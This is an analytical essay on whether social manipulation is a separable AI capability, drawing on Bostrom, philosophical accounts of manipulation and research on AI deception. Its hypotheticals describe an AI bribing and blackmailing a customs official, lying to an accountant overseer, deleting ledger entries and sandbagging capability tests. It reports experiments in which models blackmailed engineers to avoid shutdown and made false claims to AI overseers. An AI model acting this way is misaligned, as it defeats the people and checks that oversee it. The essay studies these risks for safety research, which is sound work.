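# Whether social manipulation is a separate AI capability: its overlaps with deception, strategizing and economic leverage

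## Social manipulation among Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation as one of six "cognitive superpowers", abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. It covers any way of getting people and organisations to do what one wants, whether by honest or dishonest persuasion. The worry behind the list is a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot get it back.

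Suppose an AI wants a container of computer chips to leave a port without an export licence. It finds out which customs official is on duty, learns that he is behind on his mortgage, and sends him twenty thousand dollars through a middleman, who tells him that the container holds furniture parts. The official lets the container through without inspecting it. Which of Bostrom's six superpowers did the AI use?

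Reading the official's situation and finding an approach he would accept looks like social manipulation. But the approach worked largely because of the money, and Bostrom has separate categories for earning money (economic productivity) and stealing it (hacking). Choosing this port and this official is planning, which Bostrom calls strategizing. The story about furniture parts is a lie, and Bostrom has no separate category for lying.

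### The six tasks

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pairs each superpower with the skills it requires and its strategic uses for an AI. Most of the skills in the table below come from *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019), an engineering paper that paraphrases his list. The strategic uses come from *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter. The example of AI programming for intelligence amplification comes from the blog Productivity Readers' 2020 notes on the book.

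| Superpower | Skills | Strategic use |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and related work | Bootstrapping the AI's own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Strategic planning, forecasting, analysis that improves the odds of reaching distant goals | Achieving distant goals; overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Social and psychological modelling, manipulation, rhetorical persuasion | Escaping human control; getting support; encouraging desired courses of action |
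| Hacking | Breaking into computer systems | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Work that others will pay for | Making money to spend on taking over the world |

The skills are fairly distinct, since someone can be good at finding security holes and hopeless at rhetoric. Their strategic uses overlap a good deal more. Escaping human control appears under both social manipulation and hacking, because an AI confined to a secure computer could persuade its guard to release it or exploit a security flaw. Money appears under both hacking and economic productivity. "Getting support", the use of social manipulation that matters most for bribery, is also an obvious use of money, because an AI seeking a takeover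 could buy other people's labour, silence and goodwill. Bribing the customs official therefore fits two rows of the table, social manipulation and economic productivity.

Bostrom's categories are tasks rather than parts of a mind, so the list doesn't imply that an AI has one module for charm and another for planning. His remarks on intelligence tests explain why he classifies by task. As Productivity Readers recount the point, if an AI scored an IQ of 6,455, we would have little idea what it could do, since it might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that answer test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else." A list of tasks avoids this problem because it describes what the AI can get done in the world. However, different tasks can require the same ability. Modelling what another person believes is useful for persuading him, predicting his next move in a conflict, and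 guessing his password, and Bostrom would put these under three different superpowers.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI that out-argued every individual lawyer and salesman would fall short. It would have to outmatch all advertising agencies, political parties, diplomatic services and con artists combined, along with whatever AI tools they use. Because the comparison is with everyone else, an AI could also lose a superpower without getting worse at the task, if its rivals caught up.

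Smugglers bribe customs officials without any superpower, and an AI could do the same with ordinary persuasion and an ordinary sum. Bostrom's table is therefore a somewhat misleading guide to what an AI needs, because a mix of abilities, none of them a superpower, could serve some of the same strategic uses. For example, an AI that wants human researchers to work on improving it could win them over with superhuman persuasion, or it could offer enormous salaries and persuade them about as well as a competent recruiter does.

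Bostrom opens the chapter by claiming that humans owe their dominance to a slightly expanded set of cognitive functions compared with other animals. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power, because the much larger growth of the brain before humans appeared had no such effect. Defining superpowers by performance answers part of this objection, since an AI that fails to influence anyone does not have the social manipulation superpower, however clever it is. But Davis can still ask why we should expect a cleverer AI to acquire the superpower.

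*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, finds "striking parallels" between the superpowers and his list of instrumental values, which an agent would have reason to pursue as means to almost any final goal: self-preservation, keeping its goals intact, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and acquiring resources. Intelligence amplification matches cognitive enhancement, and technology research matches technological perfection. One could add economic productivity, which is a way of acquiring resources. Social manipulation has no counterpart, because Bostrom's list gives an AI reason to influence people only while they hold something it needs or could stop it. I think this helps explain why the category is so hard to isolate, since an AI would nearly always use social manipulation strategically to obtain something that belongs to another category, such as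 computers, money or freedom from control.

### Where deception fits

The table has no row for deception, meaning causing someone to hold a false belief because this serves the deceiver. This is odd given how important deception is in the chapter. Bostrom sketches a takeover in four phases. Human researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself; the AI takes over most of that work and becomes superintelligent; it prepares in secret; and it acts in the open. *Superintelligence 8* says that during the secret phase the AI "pretends to be nice" while it makes a long-term plan, and escapes human control if it needs to. It pretends so that the programmers won't shut it down.

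So the plan depends on deception at exactly the stage when humans could still intervene. Bostrom credits the planning in this phase to the strategizing superpower, but nothing in the table settles which superpower covers the deception itself. It could be social manipulation, because the AI has to know what its programmers would find reassuring. It could equally be strategizing, because the AI has to work out that hiding its goals now will help it later, and has to keep its story consistent in the meantime. If the AI also doctors the logs that its programmers read, the deception involves hacking too.

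### Indirect reach

Self-improvement is another reason to doubt that the rows would stay separate, even if every skill in the table were distinct today. Bostrom argues that once a system is good enough at improving itself, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach", as Productivity Readers quote him. An ability is within indirect reach if the system cannot yet exercise it but can build whatever would let it do so. Bostrom includes empathy and political acumen, which people tend to think computers lack.

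An AI that is excellent at machine-learning research but very bad at dealing with people might notice that its plans keep failing because nobody cooperates. It could then collect records of negotiations and sales calls, train a new component to predict how people respond, test it, and correct it where the predictions fail. After enough rounds, it would have social skills that its developers never gave it. *Superintelligence 8* also uses AI research skill producing social skill as its example of how a narrow ability could produce a variety of others.

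The argument from indirect reach concerns how a system acquires abilities, and the abilities themselves remain distinct. An AI that builds a persuasion component could do research before it could persuade. The argument also doesn't establish how long the process takes. Learning to influence people probably requires trying things on people, who respond slowly and sometimes complain to the authorities, so an AI could be a brilliant researcher and a poor persuader for a long time. But indirect reach means that this gap can't be assumed to be permanent, so a test that finds weak social skills in an AI with strong research skills measures only its abilities at the time.

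Intelligence amplification is the most general route to the other superpowers, but other superpowers can also lead to one another. An AI with extraordinary powers of persuasion could get human researchers to improve it, and one with enough money could hire them. An AI that invents valuable technology can turn it into income if it has some basic ability to navigate the economy.

Some conversions may be harder than they look, however. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried about an AI that could only buy and sell shares, but did it well enough to acquire a very large part of the world's assets. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before tolerating such dominance by a single actor. These are reading-group comments, and neither is backed by data. Still, a fortune does keep its value only while other people honour it. An AI with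 vast wealth and no sense of how people react to such wealth could lose all of it. If that is right, economic productivity at the level Bostrom has in mind needs some social skill to protect it, and the two abilities are harder to separate at that extreme than at the scale of a single bribe.

### Five activities that cross the boundaries

A misaligned AI might gain influence through bribery and several other acts that fit more than one of Bostrom's categories. The grid below shows the part each superpower would play in five of these acts. The assignments follow from the descriptions of the six tasks; Bostrom does not sort the acts this way. The grid includes contributions at any level of skill, since people with no superpowers do most of these things every day.

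| Activity | Social manipulation | Economic productivity | Strategizing | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring people | Recruiting workers and keeping them willing | Wages | Deciding which jobs to hand out, and to whom | Optional: stolen funds |
| Bribery | Finding an approach the official will accept | The bribe | Choosing the official and the moment | Optional: stolen funds, or private information about the official |
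| Propaganda | A message that moves its audience | Paying for reach | Choosing audiences and timing | Optional: hijacked accounts |
| Lying to overseers | Knowing what they believe and what would reassure them | None needed | Deciding what to hide and keeping the story consistent | Optional: altered logs |
| Negotiating alliances | Reading the other side and winning its trust | Something to offer | Choosing allies and foreseeing betrayal | Optional: spying on the other side |

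An overseer is a person or system that checks an AI's work and can approve, correct or stop it. Intelligence amplification and technology research have no columns because none of the five activities uses them directly, although either could provide the means. For example, an AI could design a drug, sell the design and pay the bribe from the proceeds.

Social manipulation has a part in every row, always alongside another capability. Strategizing also appears in every row, but those entries may not be very informative, because almost anything done on purpose involves some planning. The planning could be trivial in a single small bribe, but it might be the hardest part of a five-year campaign to place sympathetic officials at a dozen ports. The entries under economic productivity are more informative because they differ between activities. For example, money is essential to a bribe but not to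 a lie.

The grid does not show that social manipulation is the same ability as any of its neighbours. Rowing takes both strength and timing, but a coach can still test a rower's strength alone on a machine. Calling an ability separable could mean that it can be defined without the others, that a system can have it without the others, that developers can train it alone, that testers can measure it alone, or that its risk can be assessed alone. An ability can be separable in one of these senses but not another. For example, a persuasion test could cleanly measure how far an AI shifts people's opinions in conversation but be a poor guide to the danger from the same AI once it has a bank account.

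People who build AI systems have made predictions that assume social manipulation is partly separable from other abilities. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as expecting AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Bostrom's example of indirect reach has the order reversed, with the system gaining research skill first and building social skill afterwards. Both orders are possible, and a forecast by itself is weak evidence for either, but both assume that social manipulation is a distinct ability that could arrive early or late.

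Whether social manipulation is separable, and in which of the five senses, matters to anyone who estimates the chance of an AI takeover by judging each ability on Bostrom's list on its own. If it is not separable, an AI with middling marks in every column could still do everything in the grid. The question also matters to developers and regulators who set a safety threshold for persuasion and test for it in a conversation where no money can change hands.

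## What counts as manipulation

Testers can measure manipulation separately from other abilities only if they agree on what counts as manipulation. Philosophers disagree about this, and most of them mean something narrower than Bostrom's social manipulation. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which gets compliance by threatening or imposing penalties.

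Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) works from an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans, but his reasons haven't persuaded her. He won't use force, but he could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, or make it clear that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she refuses. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, but each of the main philosophical accounts has trouble with some of them.

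### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

It is too narrow to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, changing what people do without engaging their capacity to deliberate. Subliminal advertising would fit this definition if it worked the way people imagine, with viewers buying a drink because of a message they never noticed. But the definition leaves out Irving's tactics, since Tonya is moved by his sulking only when she thinks about it. A looser definition that counts any non-rational influence takes in far too much. It would include dressing up for a job interview, which gives the employer almost no evidence about what the applicant is like day to day, yet few people would call that manipulative.

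The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits the target's reasoning, rather than bypassing it, by interfering with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has. This account fits Tonya's case better. However, people have moral, prudential and several other kinds of reasons, and Noggle points out that such accounts are hard to assess until someone specifies which kinds matter.

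Another repair is to say that manipulation bypasses awareness. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Take the customs official from the bribery example, who is behind on his mortgage. Suppose the AI fills his news feed with accurate articles about foreclosure in the week before the middleman calls. He may reason well from them, but he doesn't know that anyone chose them to make him want money. On the hidden-influence account, the AI has manipulated him.

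A lot of manipulation isn't hidden. When a teenager nags a parent for a new phone, both the nagging and the intention behind it are obvious to the parent. The example also counts against the view of some philosophers that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, as when Iago pretends to be Othello's friend while working to destroy him.

The trickery account, which Noggle defended in a 1996 paper, fits Iago better. On this account, a manipulator tries to get someone into a faulty mental state, which can be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something that matters little to the choice. Deception is then the special case in which the faulty state is a false belief. Irving's attempt to make Tonya doubt her own judgment fits well, because she ends up with a mistaken view of how reliable she is. Nagging doesn't fit, because a parent who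 gives in may simply want quiet, without having any false beliefs or misplaced emotions.

Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whose standard makes a mental state faulty. Suppose the AI misreads a new rule and tells the official that it exempts furniture parts from inspection. Under the influencer's own standard, this is an honest mistake, and a tester would have to find out what the AI believed. Under an objective standard, the tester only has to look up the rule, but honest mistakes could count as manipulation.

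The pressure account easily explains why nagging can be manipulative. It places influence on a scale from rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, to coercion, which exerts the most, with manipulation in between. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an early philosophical analysis of manipulation, give the example of a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it and could refuse, but he takes it because refusing would be awkward. The pressure account doesn't cover pure misdirection, in which the target feels no pressure. Most of its supporters accept this, and claim only that pressure short of coercion is one way to manipulate someone.

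An obvious response is to count both trickery and pressure as manipulation. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, which covers Irving's tactics better than either half alone. But this definition doesn't explain why such different tactics deserve one name. Noggle answers in a 2025 book that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure gets the target to act against her own better judgment. The parent is a problem for this answer too, because he might sensibly judge that an evening's peace is worth the price of a phone.

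Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, thinks the search for a strict definition is hopeless. He treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and having effects that the target doesn't want. In his view, no fixed set of these features is necessary and sufficient, and there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence. This may be the most useful account for designing a test, since a tester can record which features an act has without deciding whether it was manipulation. But a single "manipulation score" would then hide a choice about how to weight the features.

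### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

AI systems raise a problem that Irving doesn't, because a system might manipulate people even if nobody designed it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of manipulation with four features. One of its examples is a recommender system, software that chooses what a platform shows its users. If developers train the system to keep people watching, it could learn to steer them into long video series, because people who have already watched hours of a series are reluctant to abandon it.

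An AI system has an incentive to influence users if doing so increases the reward it gets in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a diagram in which arrows show how the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward affect one another. If a path of arrows runs from the decisions through a user's tastes to the reward, the system could get more reward by changing those tastes. An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. It isn't strictly necessary either, since an untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance.

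Intent distinguishes manipulation from accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about consciousness or moral status. One proposal they discuss is that a system intended an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and expected the action to serve its goals at least as well as any of them. To apply this test, testers need to know the system's goals and beliefs about the world, which they can't directly observe in a language model.

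Some philosophers think manipulation doesn't require a plan. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate by aiming to get her way and being reckless about how she does it. Michael Klenk's account requires only that the influencer disregards whether the method reveals reasons to the target, so software that tries out thousands of page designs and keeps whatever holds attention could qualify. Whether a plan is required affects whether manipulation is separable from strategizing in the sense of having its own definition, because requiring a plan would make some strategizing part of that definition.

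Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change him. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if he meaningfully assents to it and coerced if he doesn't. The nagged parent again fits badly, because the teenager has neither convinced him that the phone is a good idea nor left him without a choice. Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking users whether a system influenced them can prompt them to answer yes, and it's unclear whether they must know how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or merely that it exists for its influence not to count as covert.

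On one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. This is hard to apply to recommender systems because people's opinions change anyway, and there is no obvious baseline for comparison. The baseline could be random recommendations, a competitor's product or no platform at all. Deciding which changes of opinion are harmful is also a political question. But if manipulation is defined without harm, a program that intentionally picks maths exercises to improve students' beliefs about maths, without the students noticing, would count as manipulative.

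None of the four features is a skill. Incentives come from training, intent concerns how the system chooses its actions, covertness depends on what the target knows, and harm depends on what happens to the target. Two systems could be equally good at finding the words that would sway a particular official, even if only one had an incentive to look for them.

### Wrongdoing and skill

Harm is the hardest of the four to fit into a list of abilities. In another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Irving is an FBI interrogator and Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. He seems justified in manipulating her into revealing where it is. Using the same technique to get a friend to lend him money he won't repay would be much worse. If manipulation meant wrongful influence, only the second case would count as exercising the ability, even though both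 take the same skill.

Few philosophers define manipulation as wrong in this way. Allen Wood argues that moral arguments go better when words like "manipulation" refer to objective facts, which can then give us reasons to condemn or approve. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss uses "manipulation" even more broadly, roughly as a synonym for "influence". Bostrom's usage is close to Buss's, since his "social manipulation" includes honest persuasion.

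A good reason to include honest persuasion in a list of abilities is that practice at it would help a system that later turned to lying. For example, an AI that wants a customs official's help might work out that he resents his manager. It could then tell him, truthfully, that the manager has been ignoring his reports, or make up a story to the same effect. Both approaches require the same skill at working out what he resents.

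But the overlap is only partial. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) notes that a deceiver must also identify what the target can't check and keep a false story consistent. An excellent honest persuader could be bad at both. The narrower notion of manipulation is also still useful for deciding how an AI should behave. A developer may well want an assistant that can persuade a reluctant user to see a doctor, and would object only to some ways of doing it.

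Bostrom's category is also broader because it covers organisations as well as people. Rudinow describes a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself, and the officer takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. The man changed the officer's beliefs, but he changed only the psychiatrist's situation. Some philosophers call both manipulation, while Claudia Mills reserves the word for tactics that work on the target's mind. For Bostrom's purposes the man succeeded with both, but he succeeded with the psychiatrist by exploiting the admission rules, which looks more like strategizing than skill with people.

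### Rival classifications

AI researchers categorize these abilities in incompatible ways. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator doesn't always need to make someone believe something false. Their example is telling a traveller about real plane crashes to keep her off a flight.

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on deceptive AI, treats deception as the broad category. It counts a signal as deceptive if it leaves the receiver with a belief that doesn't match the sender's own, the receiver acts rationally on that belief, and the sender benefits or could benefit. To deceive, according to the survey, a system has to perceive its situation and other minds, plan, and perform the deception. The survey lists strategic reasoning under planning, and persuasion under performing, along with the use of software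 tools. It therefore treats two of Bostrom's superpowers as components of the ability to deceive, which he doesn't list.

Smith and colleagues treat persuasion, deception and coercion as three kinds of influence. Persuasion changes the target's preferences through information, arguments or framings. Deception gives the target false premises, and coercion attaches negative consequences to the target's options. They add that the three are often combined.

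| Work | Arrangement | Frightening a traveller with true crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Deception is a kind of manipulation | Manipulation |
| Chen and colleagues | Persuasion is one of the abilities behind deception | Deception, if the speaker benefits and thinks the flight is safe |
| Smith and colleagues | Persuasion, deception and coercion are siblings | Persuasion or deception, depending on whether a misleading truth counts as a false premise |

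Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the works classify different things. Chen and colleagues list persuasion among the abilities a system needs before it can deceive, which doesn't imply that all persuasion is deceptive. But the works do disagree about the traveller's case, and that disagreement affects measurements. Smith and colleagues told some models to persuade without deceiving, and used AI graders to catch false claims, which they defined as statements that the scenario's documents contradict. A model that misled its target with carefully chosen true statements could pass this check, and its success would count as persuasion, although it could count as deception under the definition in *AI Deception*.

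### Blackmail with true information

Suppose the customs official takes the bribe and the AI keeps a record of the payment. A month later, the AI writes to him that it will send the record to his superior unless he lets the next container through. The record is genuine, and the AI intends to carry out the threat.

The threat works only if the official thinks about it, so it doesn't bypass his reason. It isn't hidden, because he knows exactly how the AI is trying to influence him. It doesn't trick him either, since he believes nothing false and his fear fits his situation. On the pressure account, it could be manipulation, but only if he could reasonably refuse. The same message, written with the same skill, could therefore be pressure if he retires next week and risks embarrassment at worst, but coercion if he faces ten years in prison.

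This is coercion under Carroll and colleagues' argument about awareness, because the official knows about the influence and doesn't assent to it. Smith and colleagues would also classify it as coercion. Irving's threat to withdraw his friendship has the same structure with lower stakes, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it, as "emotional blackmail", among the tactics that people reasonably call manipulation.

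Blackmail belongs to Bostrom's category if "persuasion" includes threats, as it does when we say a robber persuaded a cashier to open the till. This broad reading suits the purpose of Bostrom's list better, because excluding threats would leave blackmail with no natural place among the six superpowers, even though it is an obvious way for an AI to make an overseer back off.

AI models have attempted blackmail in experiments. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published research on "agentic misalignment" that placed models in hypothetical scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In the blackmail scenario, models threatened engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's later account of its safety training, reports that Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time, the highest rate among earlier models. Anthropic changed its training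 and reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation.

These rates measure how often models attempted blackmail, not whether a real engineer would have given in. The fall to zero is good evidence that the newer models are less inclined to blackmail people in this scenario, but weak evidence that they have lost the ability. When Smith and colleagues instructed models to coerce other AI agents, most of the models that did so made explicit threats. The fall in blackmail may not extend to other misconduct either. A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, which also looked for failures in simulated settings, describes one agent altering records and another coaching a human proxy.

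Researchers classify even the blackmail experiment differently. Smith and colleagues cite it in their review of work on coercion, while Chen and colleagues adapt examples from it to illustrate the abilities behind deception. Anyone tallying the evidence for each ability from these two works would count the experiment under both.

Participants in the 2014 online reading group on *Superintelligence* disagreed about whether pressure on an individual is social. One described superhuman social manipulation as the ability to study the available information about a person, such as his internet activity and perhaps surveillance video, and work out what to tell him to get him to do what one wants. Another replied that this was just finding someone's "pain and pleasure points" and applying the right amount of pressure, and that there was "nothing social about that."

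Bostrom's category includes psychological modelling and covers individuals, so it doesn't exclude the blackmail case just because the AI deals with a single official. The second participant has a point if "social" means influence over groups, but the threat still depends on other people. The official fears what his superior, the police and his family would do if they saw the record, and the AI has to foresee at least some of that.

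The objection is stronger as a point about skill. Once the AI has the record, the threat is easy to write. Most of the difficulty was in getting the record, which the AI could have done through hacking or luck. An AI that sent the same letter to every official with something to hide might succeed with many of them without modelling any of them individually. Its success would be poor evidence that it could persuade an official with a clean record.

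## Deception and lying to overseers

Carroll and colleagues classify deception as one kind of manipulation, as does *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) argues that deception is a kind of manipulation because a deceiver always hides the falsehood and so undermines the target's ability to understand her options.

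If this is right, deception belongs under Bostrom's social manipulation by definition, and his table doesn't need a separate row for it. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023), Shlomo Cohen rejects both this view and the rival view that all manipulation is a kind of deception. He concludes that manipulation and deception only partly overlap.

### Manipulation without deception

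*Manipulative Actions* retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards shape behaviour. His students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, and he was soon lecturing from the hallway. This looks like manipulation, but the students didn't lie to him.

Suppose the AI that bribed the customs official works for a shipping company, and its overseer is an accountant who reviews its spending every month. The AI could flatter her with praise she might deserve, or make her feel guilty by reminding her, accurately, that her last query delayed a delivery of medical supplies. Either way, she might approve the next payment without questioning it, even if she believes nothing false about it.

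Selective use of true statements is harder to classify. If the AI describes nineteen legitimate payments and the accountant wrongly concludes that the twentieth was legitimate too, she has a false belief that serves the AI. By the ordinary definition, the AI has deceived her, even though everything it told her was true. If the same report only makes her less curious about the twentieth payment, the AI may have manipulated her without deceiving her.

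Cohen argued in *Manipulation and Deception* (2018) that some manipulation causes false beliefs without being deceptive. For example, the AI might send the accountant an accurate invoice late on a Friday, along with forty others, expecting her to misread it. Arguably, this interferes with her reasoning without giving her misleading evidence. *Deceiving versus manipulating* claims that such cases are even more common than Cohen suggests. The disagreement matters for ethics because Cohen thinks deception is morally more serious than manipulation, although the shipping company loses the money in both cases.

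### Deception without much social skill

Some deception requires hardly any understanding of people. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) define deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs. They add that deception systematically misrepresents information when doing so brings some advantage. Their definition doesn't mention persuasion, which they list as a separate dangerous capability.

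An AI can deceive an overseer by hiding a record. If it deletes a $20,000 payment from the ledger before the accountant opens it, she will believe the payment never happened. The AI needs permission to edit the ledger, and it needs to know that nobody compares the ledger with the bank statement. It doesn't need to know anything about her in particular, since the deletion would fool any accountant who relied on the ledger.

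An AI could also deliberately underperform on a test. Developers might check whether it can help design a chemical weapon, and tighten its safeguards if it answers more than half the questions correctly. To stay below the threshold, the AI has to recognise the test, guess roughly where the threshold is, and give enough wrong answers. It also needs some sense of what would look suspicious, but this is closer to arithmetic than to social skill. For example, random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test gets about a quarter of the answers right, so a score of zero would stand out.

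These cases are a problem for Cohen, who responds to his own examples by redefining deception in terms of communication. A deleted ledger entry might not count, because it isn't obviously addressed to anyone. The broader definition seems better for assessing an AI's abilities, because it includes acts that a socially inept system could still perform. Deliberate underperformance also affects tests of social manipulation. An AI that can deliberately fail a chemistry test can probably fail a persuasion test too, so a low score is reassuring only if testers have some reason to think the AI was trying.

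### The parts of a lie to an overseer

Lying directly to an overseer takes more skill. Suppose the accountant finds the payment and asks about it, and the AI says it was a consultant's fee. This lie has at least four parts, which draw on different abilities.

| Part of the lie | What it involves here | Superpower that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the overseer can check | Whether she can see the middleman's accounts | None directly; hacking could provide the information |
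| Keeping the story consistent | Giving the same explanation in June as in March | Strategizing in part; otherwise memory and record-keeping |
| Making the story credible | Naming a fee and a service that she would expect | Social manipulation |
| Choosing when to lie | Lying now, waiting for a second question, or admitting to a smaller fault | Strategizing |

Of the skills needed to lie to an overseer, only sounding credible clearly belongs to social manipulation, and how much it matters depends on the overseer. If a program matches every payment to a signed contract, how natural the explanation sounds makes no difference, so lying to it depends almost entirely on knowing what it checks and making the documents agree. An overworked accountant who can't see the contracts may have to judge the explanation by whether it sounds right.

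Keeping a lie consistent is the hardest part of deception to place in Bostrom's table. It takes some strategizing, because the AI has to foresee the questions its story will raise. But much of the task is remembering what it has already said, which none of the six superpowers covers. Each new lie adds more to remember, and this could be harder for an AI than for a person. If the company runs fifty copies of the AI, the accountant can question any of them, so the copies need a shared record of the false story, which she might find.

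Strength in one ability can also make up for weakness in another. An AI that tells the truth for a year and lies once has only one lie to maintain, and its overseer has learned to trust it. Good timing lets it succeed with a fairly unconvincing lie. So lying to an overseer draws on several abilities, and a system's success at it doesn't show which of them the system has.

### An experiment with AI overseers

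The best evidence on whether these abilities are separate in practice comes from an experiment in which Smith and colleagues prompted one AI agent to influence another. In three of the five environments, the target was an overseer that checked a company's proposal against a data-protection policy, reviewed computer code that contained a flaw, or compared a scientific report with its preregistered analysis plan. The researchers gave the overseer good grounds for rejecting every submission, and it approved only about 8% of them when the other agent was not prompted to influence it.

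In the other two environments, the agents were peers. In one, they negotiated a meeting time for their users. In the other, they worked on an AI safety research problem and shared a forum, where the influencer tried to draw the other agent away from its line of research.

Smith and colleagues used six models as influencers and three as targets in the first four environments, which produced over 52,000 usable transcripts. The research environment added nearly 5,800 runs with a somewhat different set of models. They prompted the influencer to persuade, deceive or coerce, depending on the condition, but tested only persuasion in the research environment.

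The researchers measured the effects in two ways. The first compares the baseline with valid attempts, in which the influencer tried the assigned technique and broke no rules, such as the rule against false claims when persuading. The second counts every run in which the influencer received the prompt, even if it refused or used a forbidden technique. The table below gives the results for the three kinds of oversight combined.

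| Condition | Rise in approval, valid attempts | Rise in approval from assigning the prompt | Runs containing a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 36 points | 31 points | 79% |
| Persuasion | 18 points | 19 points | 57% |
| Coercion | 15 points | 6 points | 42% |
| No influence prompt | – | – | 3.5% |

The two measures differ most for coercion, largely because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs, compared with 69% of its deception runs and 13% of its persuasion runs. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to coerce in 26% of runs and rarely refused anything else, while the other four influencers refused in at most 4% of runs in any condition. These figures may be too high, since human annotators confirmed only 43% of the refusals the AI grader flagged. Still, the large differences within Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that a model can be much more willing to use one of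 these tactics than another, whatever its underlying abilities.

The ranking of the three techniques also changed with the task. In the data-protection review, valid attempts at deception raised approval by 44 points, while coercion had no detectable effect. In the review of the scientific report, coercion raised approval by 31 points and deception by 12. The 31-point figure is probably inflated, because few runs qualified as valid attempts and they weren't a random sample. When Smith and colleagues estimated the effect from all the runs, it fell to 14 points.

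Deception also did best in the scheduling negotiation. The influencer got its preferred time in 3% of baseline runs, compared with 70% under deception, 54% under coercion and 36% under persuasion. But 45% of the coercion runs and 35% of the persuasion runs ended with no meeting, compared with 13% for deception, and these failures largely erased the average gains from coercion and persuasion. They often happened because the target offered a compromise and the influencer held out for more. Knowing when to settle is closer to strategizing than to persuasion, so a poor result here doesn't show that the influencer argued badly.

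### Conditions that mixed the techniques

In 57% of persuasion runs, the model made a false claim even though the prompt forbade fabrication. This is the most important figure for separating social manipulation from deception. The rate ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 81% for xAI's Grok 4.20, so under the same instruction GPT-5.4 mostly argued truthfully while Grok 4.20 usually mixed true and false claims.

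The data don't support the view that persuasion worked only through deception. Runs with a false claim account for 62% of the approvals in the persuasion condition, only slightly more than their share of the runs. Excluding them reduced the effect only from 19 points to 18. However, the excluded runs weren't a random sample, so the comparison can't establish how much the false claims contributed.

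It is also unclear how many of the false claims were lies. After each run, the researchers asked the influencer whether it had said anything it believed to be false. It admitted this in about a third of the persuasion runs that contained a false claim. The remaining runs could contain honest mistakes, or lies that the model didn't admit to. Under Grey and Segerie's definition, telling which would require looking at the model's internal representations, not just interviewing it.

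*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) doesn't require intent for either deception or manipulation. It considers instead whether the agent's objective encourages the behaviour or the behaviour happens by error. The jump from 3.5% to 57% suggests that trying to win approval encouraged false claims. But the influencers also talked longer than the baseline agents, which gave them more opportunities for honest mistakes.

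The deception condition had the opposite problem, because some runs that the grader recorded as free of false claims may have contained fabrications. In the code review, approval rates were similar with a false claim (48%) and without one (44%). Smith and colleagues read a random sample of 30 approvals from runs without one and found that 24 rested at least partly on assertions that no document in the scenario covered. The grader didn't count these assertions as false because no document contradicted them. This is a serious weakness in the measure of deception, because an influencer that is better at working out what its overseer can't check will look more honest.

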